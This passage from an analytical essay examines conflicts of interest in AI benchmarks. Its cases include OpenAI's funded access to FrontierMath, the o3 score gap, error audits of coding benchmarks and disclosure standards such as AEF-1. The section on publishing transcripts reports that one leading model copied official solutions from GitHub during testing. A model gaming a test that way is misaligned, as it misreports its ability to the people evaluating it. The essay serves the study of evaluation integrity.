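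The third complaint was that OpenAI had access and its rivals did not. This is true, and disclosing it does not remove the advantage. A developer that has the problems can test dozens of experimental models on them and keep the changes that raise the score, without training on any of the problems. A rival has to wait for Epoch to test its model, and then gets a score without seeing the questions. In OpenAI's defence, it paid for work that Epoch had offered to several funders, and all large developers have private tests, though those tests do not also serve as a public ranking.

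Finally, critics objected that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu confirmed this in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). A written promise would have given Epoch a stronger legal claim if someone inside OpenAI later revealed a breach. But it would not have made a breach easier to detect, which is why one contributing mathematician said a written agreement would not be very reassuring. The promise also covered only training, so OpenAI could use the problems to choose between versions of a model without breaking it.

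OpenAI's Nat McAleese went further than the promise, saying publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. The timing makes this plausible, since work on the problems had apparently begun only a few months before OpenAI announced o3, and no evidence has emerged against it. But McAleese was an interested party, and the statement covers only those two models, while OpenAI has released many others since.

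A finished held-out set would have provided a check on these problems. In his January statement, Besiroglu described the set as one "that enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but Epoch AI then explained that it was still finalising it. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's figure was accurate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). OpenAI had produced the 25% score itself, on problems whose answers it had, and nobody else could check it.

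### Why the released o3 scored about 10%

Epoch published its own results for o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model. Epoch measured about 10%, whereas OpenAI had announced about 25%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, and Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reported the gap.

Epoch AI gives three possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or let the model do more computing on each problem. It also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The model had also changed. BusinessGhana reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark, said the public o3 was a different model.

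The larger set of problems probably cannot explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among the later 290, and the December model had failed all the added problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The harness, the extra computing or the change of model must account for the rest.

None of this suggests OpenAI invented its result. Chen told viewers that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used an unusual amount of computing for each answer. But he compared an unreleased model under those settings with products people could already buy, and many viewers would have attributed the gap between 2% and 25% to the models alone.

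OpenAI's access made this kind of announcement possible. A rival had neither the problems nor the answers, so it could not have run FrontierMath privately, picked its best settings and presented the result. OpenAI later used a partial safeguard for ChatGPT Agent, a model that can operate a computer. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that OpenAI ran the model 16 times on the benchmark and Epoch graded the answers. An outside grader can catch a wrong answer that the developer counted as right, but the developer still chooses the harness.

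### Problems that OpenAI had and had not seen

If OpenAI's models had learned particular FrontierMath answers, they should do better on the problems OpenAI has than on those Epoch holds back. Epoch has published this comparison for several models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* specifies what OpenAI can access. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it has the statements and solutions of 28 problems and nothing for the other 20. The Tier 4 comparison is cleaner because OpenAI could in principle have paid someone to solve the 53 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 whose solutions it lacked.

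The table combines those results with the ones in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The figures for GPT-5 Pro count every problem it solved in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved in the held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
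| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch found no evidence in the GPT-5.2 Pro result of overfitting, which here means fitting the model too closely to the problems OpenAI had. This is good evidence against the crudest suspicion, that OpenAI fed the answers to its models, because a model that had memorised all 28 answers would not miss 21 of them.

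The results are weaker evidence about smaller advantages, because the two groups of problems may not be equally hard. If they were equally hard for GPT-5.2 Pro, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the table only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems were therefore probably easier, or had fewer errors in their official answers. Either difference could hide a real benefit from access. Suppose a model would, without access, solve 10% of the 28 problems its developer could access and 50% of the 20 held-out problems. If access raised its score on the 28 by 15 percentage points, it would score 25% and 50%, and would still appear to have no advantage.

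In the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI reports that neither this difference nor the one in Tier 4 is statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out problems, a rough 95% interval for the lower-tier difference runs from about 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to about 25 points in favour of the others. The result is therefore compatible with no advantage or quite a large one.

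Epoch could learn more by splitting the scores of Anthropic's and Google's models in the same way. Neither developer had the solutions to either group of problems, so their models' scores would show how much easier one group is. If Claude also does much better on the 20 held-out problems, the difference comes from the problems. If OpenAI's models do relatively better than Claude on the other 28, access may have helped them. Epoch's announcements of these results do not include that split.

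By reading the problems, an owner's engineers also gain a general familiarity with the benchmark's topics and answer formats. Even this comparison would miss that advantage, because it would help on the held-out problems as well as the ones they had read.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

For a long time, errors in the benchmark attracted less attention than OpenAI's access to it. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about 7% of the problems were faulty. On 11 May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It said it believed most of the flags were right and would publish new scores after a thorough human review.

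The corrected version came out on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4. Epoch also removed five problems from the lower tiers and seven from Tier 4. Altogether, the changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) and left 338 in the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to it, but that access did not keep its models ahead.

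In the same 2025 study, Epoch pooled well over a hundred runs of different models and estimated that the models of the time could together solve less than 70% of FrontierMath, however often they tried. The errors that affected individual models' scores probably also lowered this estimate. For example, the statement of one public sample problem contained an error, and several models correctly solved the problem as written but lost the point because the official answer was for the intended version.

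In its May notice, June newsletter and changelog, Epoch does not name the AI model that screened the problems or say whether OpenAI had any role in the review. The final count was about 30 problems higher than a third of the benchmark, so the human reviewers evidently did more than approve the AI's list, or else the screening continued after May.

The choice of screening model matters even when people check every flag. Suppose 20 of 100 official answers are wrong, and models A and B each correctly solve 12 of those 20 problems, including eight that both solve. The auditor screens the benchmark with A and flags every problem where A disagrees with the official answer. Human reviewers reject the flags where A is wrong and correct the 12 official answers where A is right. A gains 12 points but B gains only eight, because the official answers to the four problems that B alone solved are still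 wrong. As with OpenAI's audits of the coding benchmarks, every correction is sound, but the result still favours one competitor. An AI that checked the logic of the official solutions, rather than comparing the official answers with its own, would cause less of this bias but could still miss the kinds of errors it makes itself.

Epoch, which has no model of its own in the ranking, had already made corrections that happened to help one developer. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch could regrade the answers from earlier runs. The other had an error in the problem statement, so Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. According to Epoch AI, all the models that gained points were OpenAI's, and each correction was worth about two percentage points. Rerunning rival models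 on the corrected problem was the right precaution, but it could not reveal other faulty problems that a rival had solved and GPT-5.2 Pro had not.

An auditor can reduce this bias by screening with models from several developers and by having people check a random sample of the problems that no model flagged. Using several developers' models is harder with FrontierMath, because a model needs access to the official solutions to review them, and Epoch's contract restricts whom Epoch can share them with.

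The errors also make the comparison between seen and held-out problems less reliable, because Epoch used the uncorrected version. If the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had contained more wrong answers than the other 20, that alone would lower the models' scores on them. But the old errors could also provide a better test for memorisation, because a model that has memorised the official answers will repeat the wrong ones, which a model that reasons correctly usually won't give. Epoch could count how often OpenAI's models gave the wrong official answer in its earlier runs, and compare that with the rate for models from developers that never had the solutions. Some matches would occur because a model made the same mistake as the problem's author, but rivals' models should make those mistakes too.

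### What Epoch has changed since

Epoch now states on FrontierMath's results page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict of interest statement. None of this was public in November 2024. Epoch has also published how many solutions OpenAI has, and it gives separate scores for the held-out problems when it announces some of OpenAI's results. These changes let readers judge OpenAI's scores, but OpenAI still has exclusive access.

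Epoch has applied similar rules to its work for other developers. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* discloses near the top that Google commissioned the study and that Epoch kept editorial control. Epoch also disclosed that xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 and provided computing credits, and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the results however the model performed. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more, including a $70,000 grant in March 2025 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to improve FrontierMath. Epoch's January 2025 account of the OpenAI contract did not give a price.

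The terms of access changed more in Epoch's newer benchmarks. On its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, which mathematicians have not yet solved, Epoch AI offers developers paid access to the programs that check solutions. It promises to grant this access uniformly and never exclusively to one company. A developer can still help fund the benchmark, but its rivals can now buy the same advantage.

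In September 2026 Epoch released a set of 68 public problems, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*. Models write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so there is no secret list of answers for anyone to own. Fifty of the 68 formal problem statements came from a project at Google, which is also a competitor, but its rivals can read those statements and check them for mistakes.

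## The case for letting developers build and audit benchmarks

Rivals can check Google's contribution to FrontierMath Erdos, so they do not have to trust it. The best argument for letting developers build and audit benchmarks is that, across the whole field, it matters much less who produced the evidence if outsiders can test it. OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, have made parts of this argument but not all of it.

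### What developers have that others lack

Good benchmarks are expensive. For GDPval, a test of professional work done on a computer, OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks, and each task went through about five human reviews. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that other professionals graded the 220 public tasks by comparing each model's work with a human expert's, nine times per task. Each model therefore needed 1,980 comparisons, which took over an hour each on average. In another OpenAI benchmark, PaperBench, models try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An expert needed several full days to write the grading scheme for each paper, and *PaperBench* (2025) puts the cost of one run by OpenAI's o1 at about $8,000 before grading. Few university groups could afford to build and run tests like these.

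Developers' money is a weaker reason to let them audit benchmarks than to let them build them, because AI models can now do much of the searching for errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five models to check 50 bioinformatics tasks for under $15.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that internal teams know their systems deeply, that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that outside work can complement internal work but not replace it. However, the Forum was writing about safety assessments and expressly excluded general performance tests, so its argument applies to coding benchmarks only by analogy.

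Developers can also find a benchmark's faults first, because they have new models before anyone else and strong models reach faults that weaker ones never get to. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents must reproduce results from the code of published papers. Once the best agents were scoring near the top, the researchers used the agents' logs to find 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks with shortcuts to the answer. These would have been hard to find while agents were still failing at earlier steps. But the researchers used models that were available to anyone, so a developer's head start lasts only until release.

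Finally, developers need valid tests for their own decisions. OpenAI says it audited SWE-Bench Pro because the results inform its decisions about deployment and safety. In 2024, the ability to complete software tasks independently was a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a similar purpose for GDPval, to track how well its own and other developers' models do real work. A defender would add that a company that rigs its internal tests mainly misleads itself. This is a good reason for a developer to audit the tests it uses, but others still need to check its findings before accepting them.

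### Checking a claim that a task is broken

Anyone with access to a coding task can check a claim that its tests are unfair. They can write a fix that does what the description asks, run the tests, and see why it fails. If the tests require a function name that isn't in the description, the claim is right, even if it came from a company that was losing on the benchmark.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents, and did not let any finding of error rest on judgement alone. The auditing models had to show that a test was too strict by producing an alternative fix that it rejected, or too lax by producing a counterexample that exposed a faulty fix. Some findings can still be disputed, because someone has to decide whether the alternative fix does what a vague description asks. Of the 1,091 tasks that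 the audit classed as too strict, Claude and GPT models agreed on 963 and disagreed on 128.

Outsiders have confirmed some of OpenAI's findings. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an auditing agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 168 benchmarks. Without using OpenAI's post, the agent found major faults in both tasks, one from Pylint and one from SymPy, that OpenAI had used to illustrate unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified.

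*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) went further and checked every task in both coding benchmarks for tests that were too strict. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read a task's description and tests, and the task counted as unfair only if both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. Both flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in Pro (35%). The figure for Pro is close to OpenAI's estimate of about 30% for all kinds of fault, but without OpenAI's list nobody can tell how many of the same tasks it counted.

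Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the unfair requirements in Verified's flagged tasks, and regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed the original tests. Of these, 61% now passed. Some would have passed just because the tests were weaker, since 29% of the failed fixes passed when Claude had to loosen tests that neither model had flagged. The gap is still good evidence that many flagged tests were rejecting correct work.

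The results also support OpenAI's decision to look for over-strict tests among the tasks that its o3 model failed. The two models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best systems had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those systems had solved.

Aggarwal and Hu could measure their method's accuracy because OpenAI had published its reviewers' ratings in 2024. They tuned and tested the method on 344 tasks whose status was already known, relying on OpenAI's ratings for 269 of them. OpenAI released no such data with its two 2026 audits, so other researchers cannot build on them in the same way.

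### Benchmarks on which a rival came first

Anthropic's Claude came first on three benchmarks that OpenAI published in 2025. These results are evidence against the simplest accusation developers face, that they build tests their own models will win.

SWE-Lancer contains more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total. In some, the model writes code, which OpenAI tested by simulating a user's actions, such as logging in and uploading a profile picture, The Decoder explains. In others, the model must match the original hiring manager's choice between technical proposals. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management ones, earning about $403,000. Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks* reported that OpenAI's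 GPT-4o did worse.

On OpenAI's GDPval, graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the human expert's or better. GPT-5 came second, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. OpenAI went beyond the default setup for Claude, running it through Anthropic's own app so that it could use a new file-creation feature. The graders saw unlabelled work, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the graders might have guessed who made it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

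PaperBench is the most instructive of the three because the winner depended on the harness. In OpenAI's main set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. OpenAI had noticed that every model except Claude often stopped early, so it tried a second harness that made models use all their time and told them to work in small steps. With that harness, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude scored 16.1%. OpenAI's researchers wrote that the new prompts seemed to suit their own models better, and that Claude might have stayed ahead if the only change had been to stop models from finishing early. A less scrupulous company could have advertised the second result without misstating any number, but OpenAI published both and treated the one that Claude won as the main result.

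These results are evidence against deliberate rigging, at least by OpenAI in 2025. They are weak evidence of how often developers favour themselves, because three benchmarks from one company are not a fair sample. The press is more likely to report that a developer lost on its own test, as TechRadar did, than that it won, so the known examples probably overstate how often rivals win. Developers also choose which of their internal tests to publish. There are also counterexamples, such as OpenAI's record scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark it paid for.

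Even a complete count of winners would not show whether developers' benchmarks favor their own models. A developer that wins on its own benchmark may simply have the best model, and Claude might have won by more on a neutral version of the same test. A better study would start with a list of every benchmark that developers published in a given period, compiled before anyone looked at the results. It would then compare each developer's rank on its own benchmark with its rank on independent tests of the same skill.

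### Where checking falls short

A benchmark company or a rival developer can easily spare the staff to check a benchmark, although sceptics say that checking takes a lot of work and that few people will do it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale AI's own repair of SWE-Bench Pro took 23 engineers 404 hours, or about ten weeks' work for one person. Automated searches are cheap, but people still have to judge what they turn up. When experts reviewed 56 of the major faults that Wang and colleagues' agent had reported, they found 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. Popular coding benchmarks have attracted several outside audits, but an obscure one may get none.

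In February 2026 OpenAI called for more privately authored benchmarks, with GDPval as its example, because models cannot learn the answers from the web. But this remedy for contamination also stops outsiders from checking the tasks, and the whole argument depends on that safeguard. OpenAI has published the prompts and reference files for 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, which lets others examine a sixth of it. A defender could also ask developers to publish everything when they retire a benchmark, but that would expose errors only after developers had used the scores in advertising. Letting outsiders inspect live tasks in confidence would expose errors sooner, but someone would have to choose the outsiders and set their terms.

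Readers also cannot tell from an individual finding why the auditor looked there. If a developer examined only its own failures, outsiders can correct the bias by auditing the whole benchmark, as Aggarwal and Hu did, but they cannot correct for the timing of an audit or discover that a developer audited five benchmarks and published only the audit that helped it.

Large developers also influence the field before anyone has checked their advice. CAIS, for instance, added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard as developers were moving to it from Verified, though it did not mention OpenAI's recommendation. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro before OpenAI retracted its advice, which a defender can cite as evidence that other organisations make up their own minds. Still, OpenAI took more than four months to retract the bad recommendation. Recommending a benchmark also requires more evidence than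 criticising one. One unfair test shows that a task is broken, but before recommending a benchmark, a developer should check a random sample of all its tasks, including those its models pass. OpenAI had reported only a contamination check when it recommended Pro.

### Rules that would make the evidence checkable

The argument for letting developers audit benchmarks fails if outsiders do not get the evidence. Its defenders should therefore accept that an auditing developer has to publish the list of tasks it examined, including the ones it found sound, along with each reviewer's labels. Reviewers make mistakes, and public labels let others find them. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes tasks in coding datasets that reviewers had wrongly labelled as clear, although key information was behind a web link that models may not open. Reviewers had also approved tests that required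 the exact wording of an error message missing from the task description.

The developer would also publish the models' transcripts, because a score does not show how a model got its answer. Before Scale AI cut off internet access during its tests, one leading model copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Dan and colleagues have released 5,778 transcripts from their comparison of harnesses, so publishing on this scale is practical. If a list of faults would help developers train for a benchmark still in use, the auditor could give it to outside reviewers first and publish it later.

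Fixing the audit plan in advance would deal with much of the selection problem. Before seeing which models gain, the developer would state which tasks it will examine, what counts as broken, which models will do the screening and what result would lead it to abandon the benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu did this on a small scale. They required in advance that their method catch at least 70% of tasks known to be unfair and wrongly flag at most 15% of sound ones. They developed their instructions on 138 tasks, froze them, and scored the other 206 once. The method caught 89% of the unfair tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. GPT-6.1 Sol on its own would have wrongly flagged 18%, which is a reason to name the screening models in the plan and to use models from more than one developer.

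A competitor's plan would also need to specify when audits happen, such as every six months or whenever any model passes 75%, regardless of who is ahead. Without a schedule, a developer could run a trial audit in private and announce its plan only if it liked the result.

The benchmark's makers would have the right to see the findings before publication and to have their reply published alongside the auditor's report. Tu and colleagues' work shows how useful this can be. They reported 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's makers confirmed all of them. In one case, the instructions named one file of heart recordings but the official solution used another. Experts had missed this in several rounds of review.

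A benchmark's makers can also show that a complaint about it is wrong. Scale AI's automated audits flagged 200 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but its engineers found the complaints about 45 of them were wrong. Scale AI repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Most of the repairs (228) were to grading software or the test environment, which were not among the four groups of faults OpenAI had described. On the repaired version, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5%, so an Anthropic model still led, but by far less than Fable 5 had in July.

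Scale AI released that version in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's audit, and Dan and colleagues mention OpenAI's estimate only in passing. If Scale AI had had OpenAI's list of faults in July, it could have said which ones it accepted and started fixing them. But benchmark makers have an interest in keeping their benchmarks in use, so their right of reply should expire after a few weeks and should not let them block publication.

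## The case for disclosure and technical safeguards

When a developer publishes the evidence behind an audit, others can correct its mistakes, but they still may not know who paid for the benchmark, who could have blocked an unwelcome result, or how many versions of a model the developer tried before announcing a score. Supporters of disclosure and safeguards want to settle those matters before anyone runs a test. They would let a developer build, own or audit a benchmark on which it competes, as long as it declares its interests and follows rules that leave it little chance to favour itself.

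The Institute of Medicine's account of conflicts supports this view, because it ties the risk of undue influence partly to how much discretion a person has. If a developer pays for a benchmark but cannot see the answers, choose the harness or block publication, its interests can influence few decisions. Disclosure is still needed for the decisions that no safeguard removes, above all the choice of what to test.

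### What existing standards ask evaluators to declare

Evaluators currently declare little. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, has tried to change this with a standard, AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025 and describes it as a checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce, a non-profit research group, founded the forum with METR, RAND, SecureBio and others, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's main provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Under AEF-1, an evaluator needs at least open-ended query access to the model, enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and how results are presented, according to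 *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026).

SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, has published its own practices under AEF-1's headings. On conflicts of interest, it makes four commitments:

- It states in every public report whether it received funding. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others.
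- It never accepts funding that depends on the results.
- It lets no AI developer exercise organisational or financial control over its work.
- It discloses other potential conflicts that bear on the assessment.

The section on autonomy matters just as much for conflicts of interest. SecureBio chooses its methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. FrontierMath's first readers had no such statement about what Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing.

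AEF-1 itself has gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. It is lenient about family and friends, and an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who has given his shares in a developer to his sister, takes money from their father's charity, and gets a job offer from her during the evaluation.

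A longer look-back period and a question about relatives would close several of these gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators declare financial, professional and personal conflicts, as financial auditors must. But Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator may soften its findings to get access to the next model, and a declaration doesn't remove that incentive.

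The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone beyond disclosure for evaluators who are embedded in AI companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators. In response, the forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) said that developers should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them. If that last condition were applied to benchmarks, it could exclude Epoch AI from evaluating OpenAI's models, because OpenAI had bought 300 problems from Epoch.

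AEF-1 covers more than dangerous abilities, and one of the forum's founders, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, ranks agents on ordinary benchmarks. The standard could therefore cover Epoch's tests of OpenAI's models on FrontierMath. It would not cover OpenAI's audits of the two coding benchmarks, because OpenAI was not a third party and was evaluating the benchmarks rather than a model.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, and it covers developers' own reports. It asks a developer to name any AI model that graded the answers, describe any changes made to that model, and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other graders. The developer should also say what evidence would overturn its conclusions and whether it decided this in advance. The summary checklist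 has no item on funding, ownership or the evaluator's interests, so a developer could complete it without disclosing whether it paid for the benchmarks in its report. The first version covers only chemistry and biology, but most of the checklist would also suit a coding benchmark.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for capability benchmarks of every kind. It gathers published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into a common record and labels each result as first-party, third-party or collaborative. The label is useful because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Of the groups of results reported by several organisations, 51.9% contained differences above the system's 5% threshold, though different settings could cause this as well as bias.

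However, the field records who reported the result, so readers can learn little from it about who made the test. If Epoch runs an OpenAI model on SWE-bench Verified, the result counts as third-party even though OpenAI built the benchmark. The system also draws its descriptions of benchmarks from published material. In November 2024, the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI, so the card would have left it out too.

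The broadest request for disclosure comes from the international network of AI measurement institutes. Its best practice document is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, mostly of capability, and does not cover how to build a benchmark. A companion post, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, addresses all evaluators, including developers. It says they should disclose their relationship with the system's developer and any potential conflict in producing or reporting the results. This would apply to a coding benchmark as much as to a weapons test, but the principle is general and does not list what counts as a conflict. A developer could satisfy it by writing "we make this model", without disclosing that it had also chosen the tasks.

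### How the safeguards work and what gets past them

Holding out some tasks lets evaluators compare a model's results on tasks its developer has and has not seen. Epoch published such a comparison for FrontierMath, and SecureBio makes them regularly. The tasks must be split at random before anyone sees them, because otherwise one group may be easier.

Comparing scores on released and held-out tasks also requires many tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 300, the evaluator holds out 50, and a model solves about half of each group. Chance alone could produce a gap between the two scores of about 15 percentage points in either direction (the 95% range). Holding out 150 reduces this to about 11 points, and reducing it to five would take roughly 770 tasks in each group. The Canadian institute gives another reason to hold out a large share: developers can use the released tasks to generate similar training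 material.

Testing can expose held-out questions. Most evaluators reach a commercial model through its developer's servers, so they have to send the questions there. The developer does not receive the answers, but it could store the questions and pay experts to solve them. A sealed testing environment prevents this if the developer is willing to put its model inside. Otherwise, the evaluator has to rely on the developer to honor a contract.

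A canary string is a long, unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has probably trained on a marked file. SecureBio adds canaries to its tests and searches for tasks that have leaked onto the public web.

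The canary string protects only the copies that carry it, and only if developers filter for it. Someone who quotes a task on a forum will probably leave the string out, and a translation or paraphrase will lose it too. A model that cannot complete the string may therefore still have been trained on the tasks. The string would have done little for SWE-bench, whose answers were already in the public histories of Django and other projects before the benchmark existed.

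Reporting only summary results limits what a developer learns from being tested. SecureBio gives developers overall statistics so that they cannot identify particular tasks and work on those. It also withholds the solutions and scoring information for its private tests.

A developer can still use total scores to choose between models. Suppose it submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 50%, to a test of 100 tasks. If their scores vary independently, the best will score about 59% on average, and the developer can announce that score. The evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or publishing every score.

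Secrecy about individual tasks also keeps outsiders from finding broken tests. STREAM offers a compromise for sensitive material, in which the developer gives the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. A benchmark owner could do the same with its results for each task. Readers would then rely on the outside body's competence and independence rather than on the owner's word alone.

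A fixed harness stops a developer from tuning the conditions for its own model while its rivals run on default settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says grading should always be the same for every model. It says prompts and settings should also be the same when the purpose is to compare models under identical conditions, but may differ when the purpose is to measure the most each model can do, since a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about that model's ability.

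A fixed harness can itself be unfair. In OpenAI's PaperBench, Claude won under one harness and o1 under another, even though both models used the same harness each time. A conflicted designer could choose the harness that favours its own model and still truthfully say that everyone ran under the same rules. It would be better to publish two scores, one under a common harness chosen before the first run and one under each developer's preferred set-up, with the same spending limit. The Network advises recording every round of tuning, with its reason and effect, and these records would show whether one model had received more attention.

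Version numbers and a change log record changes made to a benchmark after release. The maker labels every score with the version of the tasks, tests and harness that produced it, and reruns the leading models after each correction. Epoch's log for FrontierMath shows that scores from before June 2026 come from a different version of the test. When a developer has withdrawn an older model and the maker cannot rerun it, that model's score has to stay with the old version.

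A correction log can be accurate even when the corrections consistently favor one developer. To make such a pattern visible, each entry would need to record who reported the fault, why they examined that task, and which models gained or lost from the correction. If one developer's staff had reported 40 faults, and the corrections had raised its own model's score by 25 points and its nearest rival's by 10, readers would have a reason to check the tasks that the developer never questioned.

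Blind grading hides which model wrote an answer. It matters mainly when people or AI models do the grading, because authorship does not affect the results of a program that runs tests. Blinding is only partly effective because a model's style can reveal its identity. GDPval's graders, for example, might have recognised Claude by its first-person answers. An AI grader may also prefer writing like its own, even without identifying the author. Removing names, standardising the layout and using graders from several developers all help, but they do not correct a marking scheme that rewards one model's habits.

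Blinding could do more good in audits, where nobody seems to use it fully. Reviewers don't need to know which models passed a task to decide whether it is broken. An audit manager could give them a mix of tasks the developer's model failed, tasks it passed and tasks chosen at random, with all the results removed. OpenAI's July audit was only partly blinded, because its engineers knew that the filter had flagged every task they saw.

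### A disclosure statement for SWE-bench Verified

None of the existing standards would require a developer auditing a benchmark to state where its own model ranks, or which models helped select the tasks. A short statement could cover both, along with money, control and personal ties. The table shows a completed statement for SWE-bench Verified.

| Field | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
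| Funding | OpenAI recruited 93 developers to review the tasks | The cost, and whether OpenAI paid the SWE-bench team |
| Ownership | The tasks come from open-source projects, and the SWE-bench website carries instructions for running them | Any agreement on who may change or retire the benchmark |
| Access to tasks and answers | Anyone can obtain the tasks, tests and official fixes | Whether OpenAI's model builders used the selected tasks before release |
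| Right to block publication | Anyone can run the benchmark and publish a score | Whether either partner could veto the joint release |
| Equity and employment | OpenAI employed its own staff on the project | Staff shareholdings, and the academics' and reviewers' ties to AI developers |
| Models used to build, filter or grade | People rated the tasks and automatic tests grade the answers. For the 2026 audit, o3's results determined which problems people reviewed | Whether AI models assisted the 2024 selection |
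| Maker's own rank | GPT-4o scored 33.2% at release. In February 2026 GPT-5.2 was about a point behind the leader, Claude Opus 4.5 | How the models would rank without the 82 problems that OpenAI judged faulty |

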